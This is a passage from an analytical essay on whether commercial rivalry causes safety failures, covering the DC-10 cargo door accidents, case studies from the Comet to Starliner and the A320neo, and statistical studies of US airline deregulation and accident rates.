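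### Warnings before and after Windsor

McDonnell Douglas first saw this failure in July 1970, when a cargo door blew off an aircraft during a ground pressure test and the floor gave way, as Design News' *Designed for Disaster* recounts. The company added the vent door to the design but did not change the floor or the cables. FAA inspectors knew about the blowout and ordered the company to correct the problem, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. The agency certified the DC-10 a year later.

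Airlines then had trouble closing the doors, and McDonnell Douglas received more than a hundred reports of this before the first accident, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television programme. Three airlines also reported that the electric latch motors were failing. The wiring was too thin to supply enough power, so on 30 May 1972 the company issued a service bulletin recommending that airlines install thicker wire. Thirteen days later, American Airlines had not yet made the change, and no rule required it to.

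On 12 June an American Airlines DC-10 was preparing to leave Detroit with 56 passengers and 11 crew. The worker closing the rear cargo door listened for the motor to stop, but then the handle would not go down. He forced it with his knee. The vent door did not close properly, but the warning light in the cockpit went out.

The cargo door came off at about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the rear cabin floor fell into the hold, which jammed the rudder and cut the tail engine's cables and half of the elevator cables. The pilots still had some control of the tail and could steer by changing the thrust of the two wing engines, and they landed back at Detroit. Eleven people had minor injuries. The back of the aircraft was nearly empty, so the section of floor that collapsed had little weight on it.

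The NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations on 6 July. The first was to make it physically impossible to stow the handle or close the vent door unless the pins were in place. The second was to put relief vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that the floor would survive even if the door failed again.

John Shaffer, who ran the FAA, wrote back the next day that airlines were checking their doors every 100 flying hours and would make two modifications within 300 hours. He added that it might not be feasible to provide complete venting. The DC-10 in the Windsor accident had flown about 6.7 hours a day since its delivery, and at that rate 300 hours would have taken about six weeks.

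Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the General Dynamics division that built the cargo doors for McDonnell Douglas. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, he argued in a memo to his manager, J. B. Hurt, that successive changes since 1968 had made the door less safe and that the floor was inherently prone to catastrophic failure. He thought doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years, and added, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane."

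Applegate wanted Convair's senior managers to press McDonnell Douglas for a proper remedy, but they did not. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the ethics of the affair, attributes this to a "reliance clause" in Convair's contract. If Convair disagreed with the design philosophy, it had to object during the design stage or pay for any changes that followed. McDonnell Douglas was already delivering DC-10s, so an objection in 1972 could have left Convair with a large bill for altering them.

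Convair never passed the memorandum on to McDonnell Douglas, so it does not prove, as people often claim, that McDonnell Douglas knew what would happen. The company could understand the danger without it, from its own pressure test and then the Windsor accident. The memorandum is evidence that a competent engineer, with the facts available in June 1972, could see that the proposed changes to the door were not enough.

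### An agreement instead of an order

After the Windsor accident, FAA staff drafted an airworthiness directive requiring airlines to fix the door. McDonnell Douglas asked the agency to let it handle the fix through service bulletins instead. Shaffer agreed to this in a phone call with a senior company executive, and the FAA never issued the directive. Critics later called the arrangement the "gentleman's agreement".

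A directive sets a deadline, after which unmodified aircraft may not fly. The FAA also publicises it and notifies foreign governments, so airlines worldwide should learn that the problem is serious. A service bulletin does not have this legal force. It goes to the aircraft's owners and attracts little attention.

On the 1976 programme, Shaffer defended his decision by saying that the agency knew what was wrong and how to fix it. He said he recalled a promise to finish the work on every aircraft by that Friday evening. That recollection is hard to reconcile with his own letter of 7 July, which gave airlines 300 flying hours. A quick voluntary repair could still have been sensible, because an order takes time to draft and enforce. But the FAA could have accepted the company's offer and then issued the directive to catch anyone who had not done the work.

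McDonnell Douglas acted quickly. A week after the accident it told airlines to cut a peephole about an inch wide in each door, so that ground crews could see the locking pins, and to add a placard with instructions. On 3 July it issued another bulletin, calling for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle down. Many airlines made the changes and retrained their staff.

None of these bulletins dealt with the floor. The FAA had told the NTSB that it would consider the recommendation on vents, but nobody had acted on it by the time the next door failed.

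### Turkish Airlines flight 981

When McDonnell Douglas issued the bulletins, it had several finished DC-10s waiting for delivery, including one it later sold to Turkish Airlines. Company records indicated that workers had fitted the support plate to this aircraft, but they had only begun the job, by roughly filing down part of the locking mechanism.

After delivery, another modification to the door was not done according to McDonnell Douglas's instructions. The locking pins and the warning switch were out of adjustment, and one of the spacers on a switch fitting was not of aeronautical quality.

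On 3 March 1974 the aircraft stopped in Paris on its way from Istanbul to London. A strike at British Airways had left many travellers looking for seats, and 216 more people boarded. The worker who closed the rear cargo door noticed nothing unusual. Nobody checked the door through its peephole, which the French investigators thought was too narrow to use easily.

The latch motor had stopped about 19.5 millimetres short of full extension, almost the same distance as at Windsor, where it was about 18.7 millimetres. At about 11,000 feet, the mounting bolts broke and the door came off. The floor collapsed, and six passengers fell out of the aircraft in their seats. The crew lost the elevators and the tail engine, and the aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later.

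The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, attributes the different outcomes at Windsor and Ermenonville to the load on the floor. According to the FAA, the seating on the Turkish aircraft also worsened the damage. The crew at Windsor survived partly because few people were sitting at the back. That should have made the first accident more alarming, since most DC-10 flights would be fuller.

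Within four days of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to make the changes that McDonnell Douglas had recommended in 1972. Later that month, it also required a redesigned "closed-loop" locking system. The amended order, *AD 74-08-04* (1975), required airlines to install the inspection ports and placards and check the doors before the next flight, unless they had already done so.

A subcommittee of the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee opened hearings on 27 March. Congressional investigators later accused the FAA of a sluggishness that "approaches an indifference to public safety" and of leaving too much to the manufacturer.

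### Would an order have saved the aircraft?

The French commission of inquiry criticised the FAA for relying on recommendations and said that regulators should issue a directive when safety is at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". In hindsight, the FAA is less certain that a directive would have prevented the crash. The records already showed the work as complete, so an airline checking them would have found nothing left to do.

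That is a serious objection, though it probably goes too far. The factory might have taken more care over a legal requirement than over its own recommendation, and inspectors might have examined the doors instead of trusting the records. A public order might also have led Turkish Airlines to insist that someone look through the peephole. These are only possibilities, and nobody has established how McDonnell Douglas came to record work it had not done. Bruce Page, who wrote *Destination Disaster* (1976) with two other journalists, said they had pursued the question through testimony taken by lawyers and still could not answer it.

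Relief vents would have been a more reliable safeguard, because they would not have depended on the door, the paperwork or the ground crew. In July 1972 the FAA doubted that complete venting was feasible. Three years later it ordered manufacturers and airlines to make the floors of all wide-bodies then in service able to withstand the sudden opening of a large hole. Chuck Miller, a former head of aviation safety at the NTSB, said in 1976 that he had heard a figure of $14 million in connection with the work and that the FAA had extended the deadline by a year.

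In the lawsuits after the crash, according to Page, McDonnell Douglas tried to put all the responsibility on Turkish Airlines, which it considered highly inexperienced. The evidence supports part of this defence. The airline was flying an aircraft whose cargo door had badly adjusted parts, someone had botched a modification while the aircraft was in service, and a look through the peephole should have revealed the problem. The company could also point out that it had issued its bulletins promptly and that the FAA had agreed to them.

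But the French investigators treated the design of the door as the underlying cause. McDonnell Douglas had also sold the aircraft without a part that its records listed as installed. The defence is even weaker for the floor, which the airline did not design and which had already collapsed twice when a door opened. A door failure should not have disabled the controls, even if the door was badly maintained.

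### What Lockheed did differently

The clearest difference in safety margin between the two aircraft was in the hydraulic systems, which use fluid to move the control surfaces. The DC-10 had three and the TriStar had four. Lockheed also put a shutoff valve in one of the lines to the tail, so that a leak near the rear engine would not drain the whole system.

In September 1981 the tail engine of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar broke apart near New York and disabled three of the four hydraulic systems, but the crew landed safely with the fourth. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The debris drained all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, and 111 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City. The FAA then required a shutoff valve on the DC-10.

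The two engine failures were not identical, but the comparison is still good evidence that Lockheed had built in a useful safety margin. Lockheed was under at least as much competitive pressure as McDonnell Douglas, since it was later to market and much closer to bankruptcy. Having a rival therefore cannot by itself explain the DC-10's thinner margin.

The TriStar's extra hydraulic system added some cost and weight, but the delay from Rolls-Royce's bankruptcy and the small market for two similar aircraft explain Lockheed's losses more convincingly. Its commercial failure therefore doesn't show that the market punished it for being careful.

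Lockheed was not safer in every respect, since the 1975 order on cabin floors covered the TriStar as well as the DC-10, the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300. All four manufacturers had designed floors that the FAA no longer considered strong enough, which suggests that the industry had underestimated the danger of a large hole in the fuselage. McDonnell Douglas had less excuse than the others after July 1970, when one of its own floors failed.

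### How much the race explains

The first of the four links between rivalry and harm is well supported, since Lockheed was selling a nearly identical aircraft. The third and fourth are also fairly well supported, because the door and floor had too little safety margin and relief vents would very probably have saved flight 981. The second link, whether McDonnell Douglas made different decisions because of its rival, is harder to establish.

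*DC-10 Case* argues that without such intense competition, the door might have received more attention, and the aircraft might have had more redundancy in its warning systems and a shutoff valve in its hydraulics. This is a reasonable inference from the timing and the size of the stakes. But neither the technical records nor the known passages of Applegate's memorandum show anyone choosing a weaker part to deliver before Lockheed. The records describe loads, wiring and latches, and the passages concern the door, the floor and who might have to pay.

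Haste could explain why McDonnell Douglas added a vent door after the 1970 test instead of redesigning the floor, which would have threatened its lead. It cannot easily explain the period after Windsor, when the DC-10 was already in service and the company had almost 21 months to do something about the floor before the Paris crash.

By then a different competitive pressure may have mattered more. The TriStar had entered service only seven weeks before the Windsor accident, and a public order from the FAA would have drawn attention to the DC-10's problem while airlines were still deciding which aircraft to buy. *DC-10 Case* gives this as the reason for the agreement, and adds that the FAA then had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it.

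The motive is plausible for McDonnell Douglas but less so for the FAA. Lockheed was also American, so an agency trying to promote the industry had no obvious reason to protect McDonnell Douglas against Lockheed. Shaffer may have trusted the manufacturer, or been reluctant to embarrass any American aircraft maker.

Miller objected to the idea that safety and profit compete. He argued that a firm can save money by neglecting safety only for a short time, citing the DC-10 as an example. Economists have since used the aircraft's accidents to measure how much investors punish a manufacturer. Miller was probably right about McDonnell Douglas's long-term interests, but in 1972 the company had orders to win. Nobody had yet died because of the cargo door, so it could still look like a publicity problem.

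A later accident suggests that this sort of delay can happen even when a manufacturer has no close rival. In February 1989 a cargo door came off a United Airlines 747 after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. A door on a Pan Am 747 had opened in 1987, and the NTSB criticised Boeing and the FAA for failing to act on that warning in time. No other manufacturer was selling an airliner as large as the 747.

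## Five cases that test the link between rivalry and failure

People study the 737 MAX and the DC-10 because they crashed. Both had close rivals, but so did most of the airliners that have flown safely for decades. Studying only disasters therefore cannot show that rivalry causes them, which social scientists call the selection problem.

We can learn little from disasters alone about whether rivalry raises risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose manufacturers launch 100 aircraft, 90 of them against a close rival, and one in ten ends in disaster whether it has a rival or not. Nine of the ten disasters will then involve a rival. If rivalry instead doubles the risk, there will be 18 disasters among the 90 aircraft with rivals and one among the other ten, so about 95 percent of disasters will involve a rival. Reliably telling 95 percent from 90 percent would take a couple of hundred disasters.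 The doubling is much easier to see if we also count the aircraft that did not crash, because we can then compare a disaster rate of 20 percent with rivals to 10 percent without.

A handful of cases is too few to estimate rates like these, but they can rule out the crudest claims, such as that fierce rivalry always ends in disaster. They cannot show that rivalry is harmless, just as a healthy old smoker does not show that smoking is safe. Cases are more useful if they also differ in whether the firm was ahead or behind, whether anyone knew about the fault, and who could have stopped the programme.

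### The Comet had no jet to catch

The de Havilland Comet was the world's first jet airliner. The British state airline BOAC began carrying passengers in it on 2 May 1952, more than two years before Boeing's first jet transport prototype flew. The Comet's maker had decided after the war that building another conventional airliner would be a mistake and that jets could put de Havilland a step ahead, according to its chief designer.

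A jet could make money only if it flew very high and weighed very little. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50 percent greater than usual. Every flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax again. After many such cycles, metal can crack from fatigue, even at a load it would easily survive once.

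On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Another broke up near Naples on 8 April, killing 21. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst from the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones made before the test. De Havilland had expected it to last about 10,000. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The minister told Parliament that the court gave no definite cause for the Naples accident because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

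The design shows little sign of haste. De Havilland spent more than five and a half years on the Comet before it carried passengers, and designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure when British rules required only twice. In 1953, after engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, the company pressurised a test section about 18,000 times before it cracked, also at the corner of a window. Lasting that long seemed to prove that the cabin was safe.

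But de Havilland had earlier pressurised the same section to twice its working pressure. Sir Arnold Hall, who ran the research centre, thought this might have prolonged the section's life. A heavy load can stretch the metal at a corner so that the surrounding metal squeezes it afterwards, which slows cracking. The earlier strength test had therefore probably made the company's fatigue test misleading. The court found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice.

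Haste is easier to see after the Elba crash. BOAC suspended its Comet flights, and a committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board spent about five weeks looking for possible causes and decided that fire was the most likely. The Registration Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, told the minister that the planned modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The separate Air Safety Board also recommended a return to service, though it acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, when most of the Elba wreckage was still on the seabed, and the Naples crash followed sixteen days later.

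The two boards were less independent than they looked. Aircraft makers and airlines had seats on the Air Registration Board, and Brabazon sat on both boards. Hall, who later directed the investigation that identified fatigue, was a member of the Air Safety Board. Both boards relied on the same incomplete investigation, so consulting both gave little extra protection.

BOAC and de Havilland had a valuable lead to protect, and a long grounding would have hurt British prestige. But the court did not find that anyone had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. The Comet failed despite being ahead of every rival, and that lead may have made it harder to prolong the grounding.

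### The Tu-144 raced Concorde without a market

The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde were supersonic airliners developed with government money. The competition between them was mainly for prestige. Concorde's only buyers were the national airlines of Britain and France, and Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, flew the aircraft the state gave it.

The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. On 3 June 1973 one broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing its six crew and eight people on the ground. Concorde had also flown that day, so some people suspected that the Soviet pilots had been trying to outdo it. Others thought they had swerved to avoid a French fighter that was photographing them. French and Soviet investigators found no fault in the aircraft and declared the cause unknown.

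Aeroflot began carrying passengers in the Tu-144 in November 1977 and stopped after 55 passenger flights. Days before the last one, a newer version of the aircraft caught fire on a test flight, and two of its crew died in the forced landing. Concorde entered service in January 1976 after more than 5,000 hours of test flying, and it flew until 2003. Its only fatal crash was near Paris in July 2000, when debris from a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and 113 people died. Concorde's tyres had burst before, and in 1979 debris from a burst tyre punctured a Concorde's fuel tanks at Washington.

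The race to build a supersonic airliner may have pushed the Soviet Union to fly the Tu-144 too early, but Concorde was in the same race and had a much longer career. An obvious difference between the two programmes is that the Soviet state built, approved and operated the Tu-144, with no outside regulator or customer to object. We can still learn little about safety from the comparison, because nobody established why the Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show, and the Soviet Union published little about the programme.

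### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two sections of a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had known about the weakness for more than eight years. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although the design required it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. Ray wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed, and one warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

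In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring that the designers had expected gas never to reach. A year later, managers at Marshall formally accepted that the second O-ring was not a dependable backup, but shuttle flights continued.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and called what she found the normalization of deviance. The term means the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. At NASA it worked like this:

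1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They studied it, and found a partial remedy or a reason to think it would stay within limits.
3. Managers formally accepted the remaining risk.
4. The shuttle flew and came back safely.
5. When new damage appeared, people compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design.

Each decision could look reasonable, but together they moved the standard a long way. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules to meet a schedule. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she concluded from the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, she argues that engineers and managers together developed a view of the joint that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of a problem.

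NASA was certainly under schedule pressure. It planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained it. Technicians had to take 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles, and some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's boosters later turned out to have O-ring damage too.

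The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger took off at 36°F. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) was harsher than Vaughan. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and costs ahead of safety, although engineers had recognised the problem early enough to redesign the joint. The unanswered memos support this view, but Vaughan's account better explains why, as the committee found, nobody suggested grounding the fleet. Both accounts can be true if the schedule made people demand more evidence before they would stop flying. The disagreement still matters because a later deadline would relieve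 pressure without restoring a standard that people had forgotten they had lowered.

Rivalry played only a modest part in the loss of Challenger. NASA competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites, and the House committee admitted that Congress and the administration had encouraged it to aim for "internationally competitive flight costs". But NASA had been promising cheap, routine flights since the start of the shuttle programme. Australian Aviation reports that the Reagan administration stopped NASA from competing for commercial satellite launches in mid-1986. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts after insulating foam damaged the shuttle's wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger, even though the commercial competition had ended long before.

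Competition may have mattered earlier, when Thiokol won the booster contract in 1973. NASA's evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development but chose it mainly because it was cheapest. They also praised its joint for having two O-rings, and Thiokol changed the seals after winning, so price competition does not fully explain the flawed joint.

### Starliner and the wish for two suppliers

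In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract for its Starliner capsule was worth up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX's for Crew Dragon up to $2.6 billion. The prices were fixed, so each company paid for its own overruns, and an extra test could reduce its profit.

Starliner first flew without a crew in December 2019. Its clock was off by eleven hours, so it fired its thrusters at the wrong time, used too much fuel and could not reach the station. Boeing repeated the test in May 2022, and the capsule reached the station, although several thrusters failed on the way. A SpaceX capsule had exploded during a ground test in April 2019, but the company carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing launched its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024, four years after SpaceX.

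Thrusters failed again as Starliner approached the station. The trip was supposed to last eight to fourteen days, but the capsule stayed in space for 93 while engineers assessed whether it was safe. It came back without the astronauts that September, and they returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025, according to NASA. The agency later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, as Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* explains.

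NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the results a year later. The investigators blamed both Boeing and NASA. In the findings SpaceQ quotes, they criticised Boeing's systems engineering and supervision of subcontractors. They also found that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited what it knew about the capsule, and that the agency's crew programme had put its suppliers' success ahead of technical rigour. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that Boeing had been allowed to operate the propulsion system outside its qualified limits, and that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had led to "decision fatigue".

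Starliner's thrusters had also given trouble before. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that inquiries after the uncrewed flights had not found the root causes of major faults or done enough about them, according to California Insider. This looks like normalization of deviance, although much of the technical evidence is still secret. In February 2026 the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown, and Isaacman said NASA would not put another crew on Starliner until engineers had found and corrected it (Central Florida Public Media, 2026).

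The most relevant finding is that NASA's wish for two different, competing spacecraft sometimes overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems, according to Aerospace America. NASA wanted both so that a problem with one would not leave it without a way to reach the station. Isaacman wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", according to The Space Review.

The pressure that the investigators documented came from NASA's wish to keep a second supplier rather than from a race with SpaceX, although Boeing may well have feared falling further behind. NASA was also responsible for deciding whether Starliner was safe enough for its astronauts. But having two suppliers also helped, because NASA could send Starliner home empty and bring the crew back on Crew Dragon.

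Isaacman is not a neutral witness, because he had twice paid to fly in SpaceX capsules before he ran NASA and was criticising his predecessors' decisions. But the investigators finished their work in November 2025, before he took over. Boeing did not publicly dispute the findings, and said in a statement published in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* that it had already made cultural changes in line with them.

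### The A320neo was finished faster than the MAX

Airbus and Boeing both put new engines on old narrow-body designs at about the same time and for many of the same customers. Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010 and delivered the first one in January 2016, about 61 months later. Boeing took about 69 months to bring the 737 MAX from launch into service. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain why the 737 MAX was the more dangerous aircraft.

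Airbus had reasons to hurry, because the Canadian company Bombardier was developing a smaller airliner, the CSeries, with a similar new engine, and Boeing might have launched an all-new aircraft. But Airbus chose when to start, while Boeing had to respond after American Airlines turned to Airbus.

The A320 was also easier to change than the 737. It dates from the 1980s and stands higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted under its wings more easily. Its computers already controlled the main flight surfaces and compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors. Much of the A320neo's safety margin therefore came from decisions Airbus had made about 25 years earlier, and is little evidence of how carefully Airbus behaved after 2010.

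In 2019 engineers found that the nose of some versions of the aircraft could rise too far during certain manoeuvres, because the automatic protection against this was less effective than intended. European regulators restricted how airlines could load those versions until Airbus changed the software. Pratt & Whitney, which makes one of the two engine types, also found contaminated metal in some engine parts, and from 2023 airlines had to park hundreds of aircraft for inspections.

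In a more alarming failure in October 2025, an older JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers. Airbus suspected that solar radiation had corrupted data in a flight-control computer. Within a month, regulators ordered airlines to fix about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, including neos, before flying them with passengers again. By contrast, the FAA let the MAX fly for more than four months after the Lion Air crash without a software fix. The comparison is a little unfair, because Airbus could solve most of its problem quickly by reverting to earlier software.

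The A320neo has not had a disaster comparable to the MAX's, so no inquiry has examined it the way congressional staff examined the MAX. Nobody outside Airbus has read 600,000 pages of its records to see whether its engineers raised awkward questions and received poor answers. We therefore know little about why the aircraft has avoided such a disaster.

### Which pattern survives

| Case | Rival present? | Ahead or behind? | Fault known beforehand? | Independent check | Outcome |
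|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | No other jet in service | Ahead | Fatigue known as a risk, but a test seemed to rule it out | Two boards with overlapping members | Two break-ups, 56 deaths |
| Tu-144 | Yes, Concorde | First to fly, later into passenger service | Unknown | None outside the Soviet state | Fatal crashes in 1973 and 1978, then withdrawal |
| Challenger | Only for satellite launches | No close rival for crewed flights | Yes, from 1977 | Weak, and inside NASA | Seven deaths |
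| Starliner | Yes, Crew Dragon | Behind | Yes, thrusters had failed before | NASA, which wanted two suppliers | Crew safe, but returned in the rival's capsule |
| A320neo | Yes, Boeing and Bombardier | Ahead | No comparable fault known at launch | European regulator | No comparable disaster |

The amount of competition does not distinguish the failures from the success. Challenger failed with little competition, and the A320neo has avoided disaster despite intense competition. Being behind does not explain the failures either, since the Comet was ahead of all its rivals. Being behind may still add to the danger, as Boeing was behind with both Starliner and the MAX, but the evidence for this is limited to two programmes at one company.

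A different pattern fits these cases better. Before the Naples crash, the Challenger launch and Starliner's crewed flight, people had seen a serious failure and decided to fly again without fully understanding or correcting it. The organisations that could have stopped them either had their own reasons to continue or relied on evidence from people who had such reasons. The DC-10 after Windsor and the MAX after the Lion Air crash are similar, except that engineers understood the fault fairly well.

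The selection problem also affects this pattern. After a disaster, investigators can usually find an ignored warning, but nobody keeps a list of the warnings that no accident followed. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger was lost, and O-rings were damaged on several of those flights. To test the pattern, researchers would need a record of unexplained faults from many programmes, including those where continuing to fly did no harm.

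Five cases are also too few to rule out coincidence. Only the A320neo avoided a serious failure. A trait that belonged to just one of the five programmes, chosen at random, would single out the A320neo one time in five. With four unrelated traits of this kind to look through, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent.

The real traits are related to one another and harder to classify, which makes any match even less convincing.

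The cases are more useful for showing the different reasons people had to keep going. BOAC had an early lead in jet travel to protect, the Soviet Union wanted prestige, and NASA had promised a flight rate it could not reach. A commercial rival is only one of several possible sources of such pressure. In these five cases, only the Starliner investigators documented that concern about the number of competitors had influenced safety decisions, and that concern came from the customer.

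## Statistical studies of competition, profit and air safety

Studies with larger samples can include firms that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. Economists have done most of this work on US airlines, because the United States abruptly increased competition among them in 1978 and kept good accident records before and after.

### What happened after deregulation

Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled how many airlines could fly a route and what they could charge. American Action Forum's *Competition in Air Transportation* recounts how the Airline Deregulation Act ended that control. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force. New airlines entered the market and average fares fell. Critics feared that established airlines would respond by operating less carefully and neglecting maintenance. *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) reports that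 these critics pointed to large fines for safety violations and a series of crashes in 1985 and 1986.

Accident rates nevertheless kept falling. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to the accident rates of large US airlines from 1955 to 1977 and compared it with the rates up to 1990. The later rates stayed close to the trend, although they were slightly above it in the last four years. The accident rate was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

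If airlines had been skimping on maintenance or pilot training, equipment failures and pilot errors should have caused a larger share of accidents. A 1989 study by Oster and Zorn, which Rose summarises, sorted accidents by the event that started them. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent, and those that began with a pilot's error fell at least as fast as accidents in general.

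This is good evidence against a large, general decline in safety after 1978. But it does not show that competition was harmless, because flying was already getting safer. McKenzie and Shughart note that the death rate had been falling since the earliest years of commercial aviation, so what matters is whether deregulation changed the trend. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, estimated that accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year between 1957 and 1986. At that pace, the averages for two successive decades would differ by

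1 − e^(−0.07 × 10) ≈ 50 percent.

Ordinary progress could therefore account for nearly all of the 54 percent fall. Competition may have slowed that progress a little, but accident rates vary so much from year to year that a small change would be hard to detect. Airlines had also competed before 1978, mainly on service because the government suppressed competition on price. Deregulation therefore tested the effect of increasing competition and changing its form.

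Studies disagree about the trend. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Some of the disagreement may arise because the definition of an accident includes events that seriously injure someone or badly damage an aircraft without killing anyone, and these can become more common while deaths become rarer.

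The American record since then also counts against any simple link between competition and danger. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found signs that airline competition had increased overall in the past two decades, yet passenger deaths on US airlines became extremely rare. An American Eagle flight collided with an Army helicopter in January 2025, but one contributing factor was the heavy workload of air traffic controllers, who are not employed by airlines, according to AirlineRatings' *US aviation safety under scrutiny*.

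### New airlines and commuter airlines

An industry average can hide a few dangerous firms. In a 1989 study that Rose discusses, Barnett and Higgins calculated that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines but 1 in 870,000 on 19 airlines that had started flying jets after deregulation.

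That result reflects just three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, and the other 16 new airlines had none. Most studies that count all accidents, fatal or not, find that new airlines were no worse than old ones, and one found that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents per flight. New airlines did have more accidents that began with a pilot's error, about 0.6 per million departures against 0.16 for the largest established airlines. Their pilots may have had less experience or training, which is a risk of letting new firms enter a market even if none of them skimps on safety.

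Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, replaced jets in many small towns after 1978. Per boarding, their passengers died at more than three times the rate of passengers on the largest jet airlines. The gap narrows when the comparison includes only the larger commuter airlines, which usually took over these routes, and allows for their fewer intermediate stops. The risk per trip was then 0.87 deaths per million passengers, compared with 0.60 on the jets.

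The FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines the same year Congress deregulated fares. It required better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance, and set minimum equipment lists for the first time. The passenger death rate on commuter airlines then fell by more than half. Better aircraft probably helped, but the timing suggests that stricter safety rules can more than offset any harm from competition.

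Competition can also save lives by making flights cheap enough to replace car journeys. McKenzie and Warner estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found this implausible, because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel had come from people who would otherwise have driven. But even a fifth of their estimate would be more than 300 lives saved a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the ten years before her survey.

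### Profit and accidents

Deregulation happened once and affected every airline, so it offers researchers only one comparison. Profits differ between airlines and from year to year, so they allow many more.

There are three reasons to expect an airline's finances to affect its safety. An airline that is short of cash may be unable to borrow for training or new equipment. If it is close to bankruptcy, its owners have little to lose from a crash, because much of the cost would fall on creditors. Passengers cannot easily see how careful an airline is, so it can save money now by spending less on safety and risk its reputation only later.

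Early studies found no such effect. Golbe's 1986 study compared 11 large domestic airlines in 1963–66 and again in 1967–70. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rose objected that an effect could hardly have been detected in such a small sample. A researcher needs more than 400 accidents in each group to reliably distinguish a 20 percent difference in risk from chance, and 11 airlines would probably have fewer than that in eight years.

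Rose assembled a much larger sample of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her averages imply about 980 accidents, of which around 120 were fatal. She used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing the effect of low profits on accidents with the effect of an accident on profits. The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, the share of its flights that were international, and the year.

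Rose estimated *b* at −0.97, so an airline whose margin rose by 5 percentage points would have about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about 10 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more.

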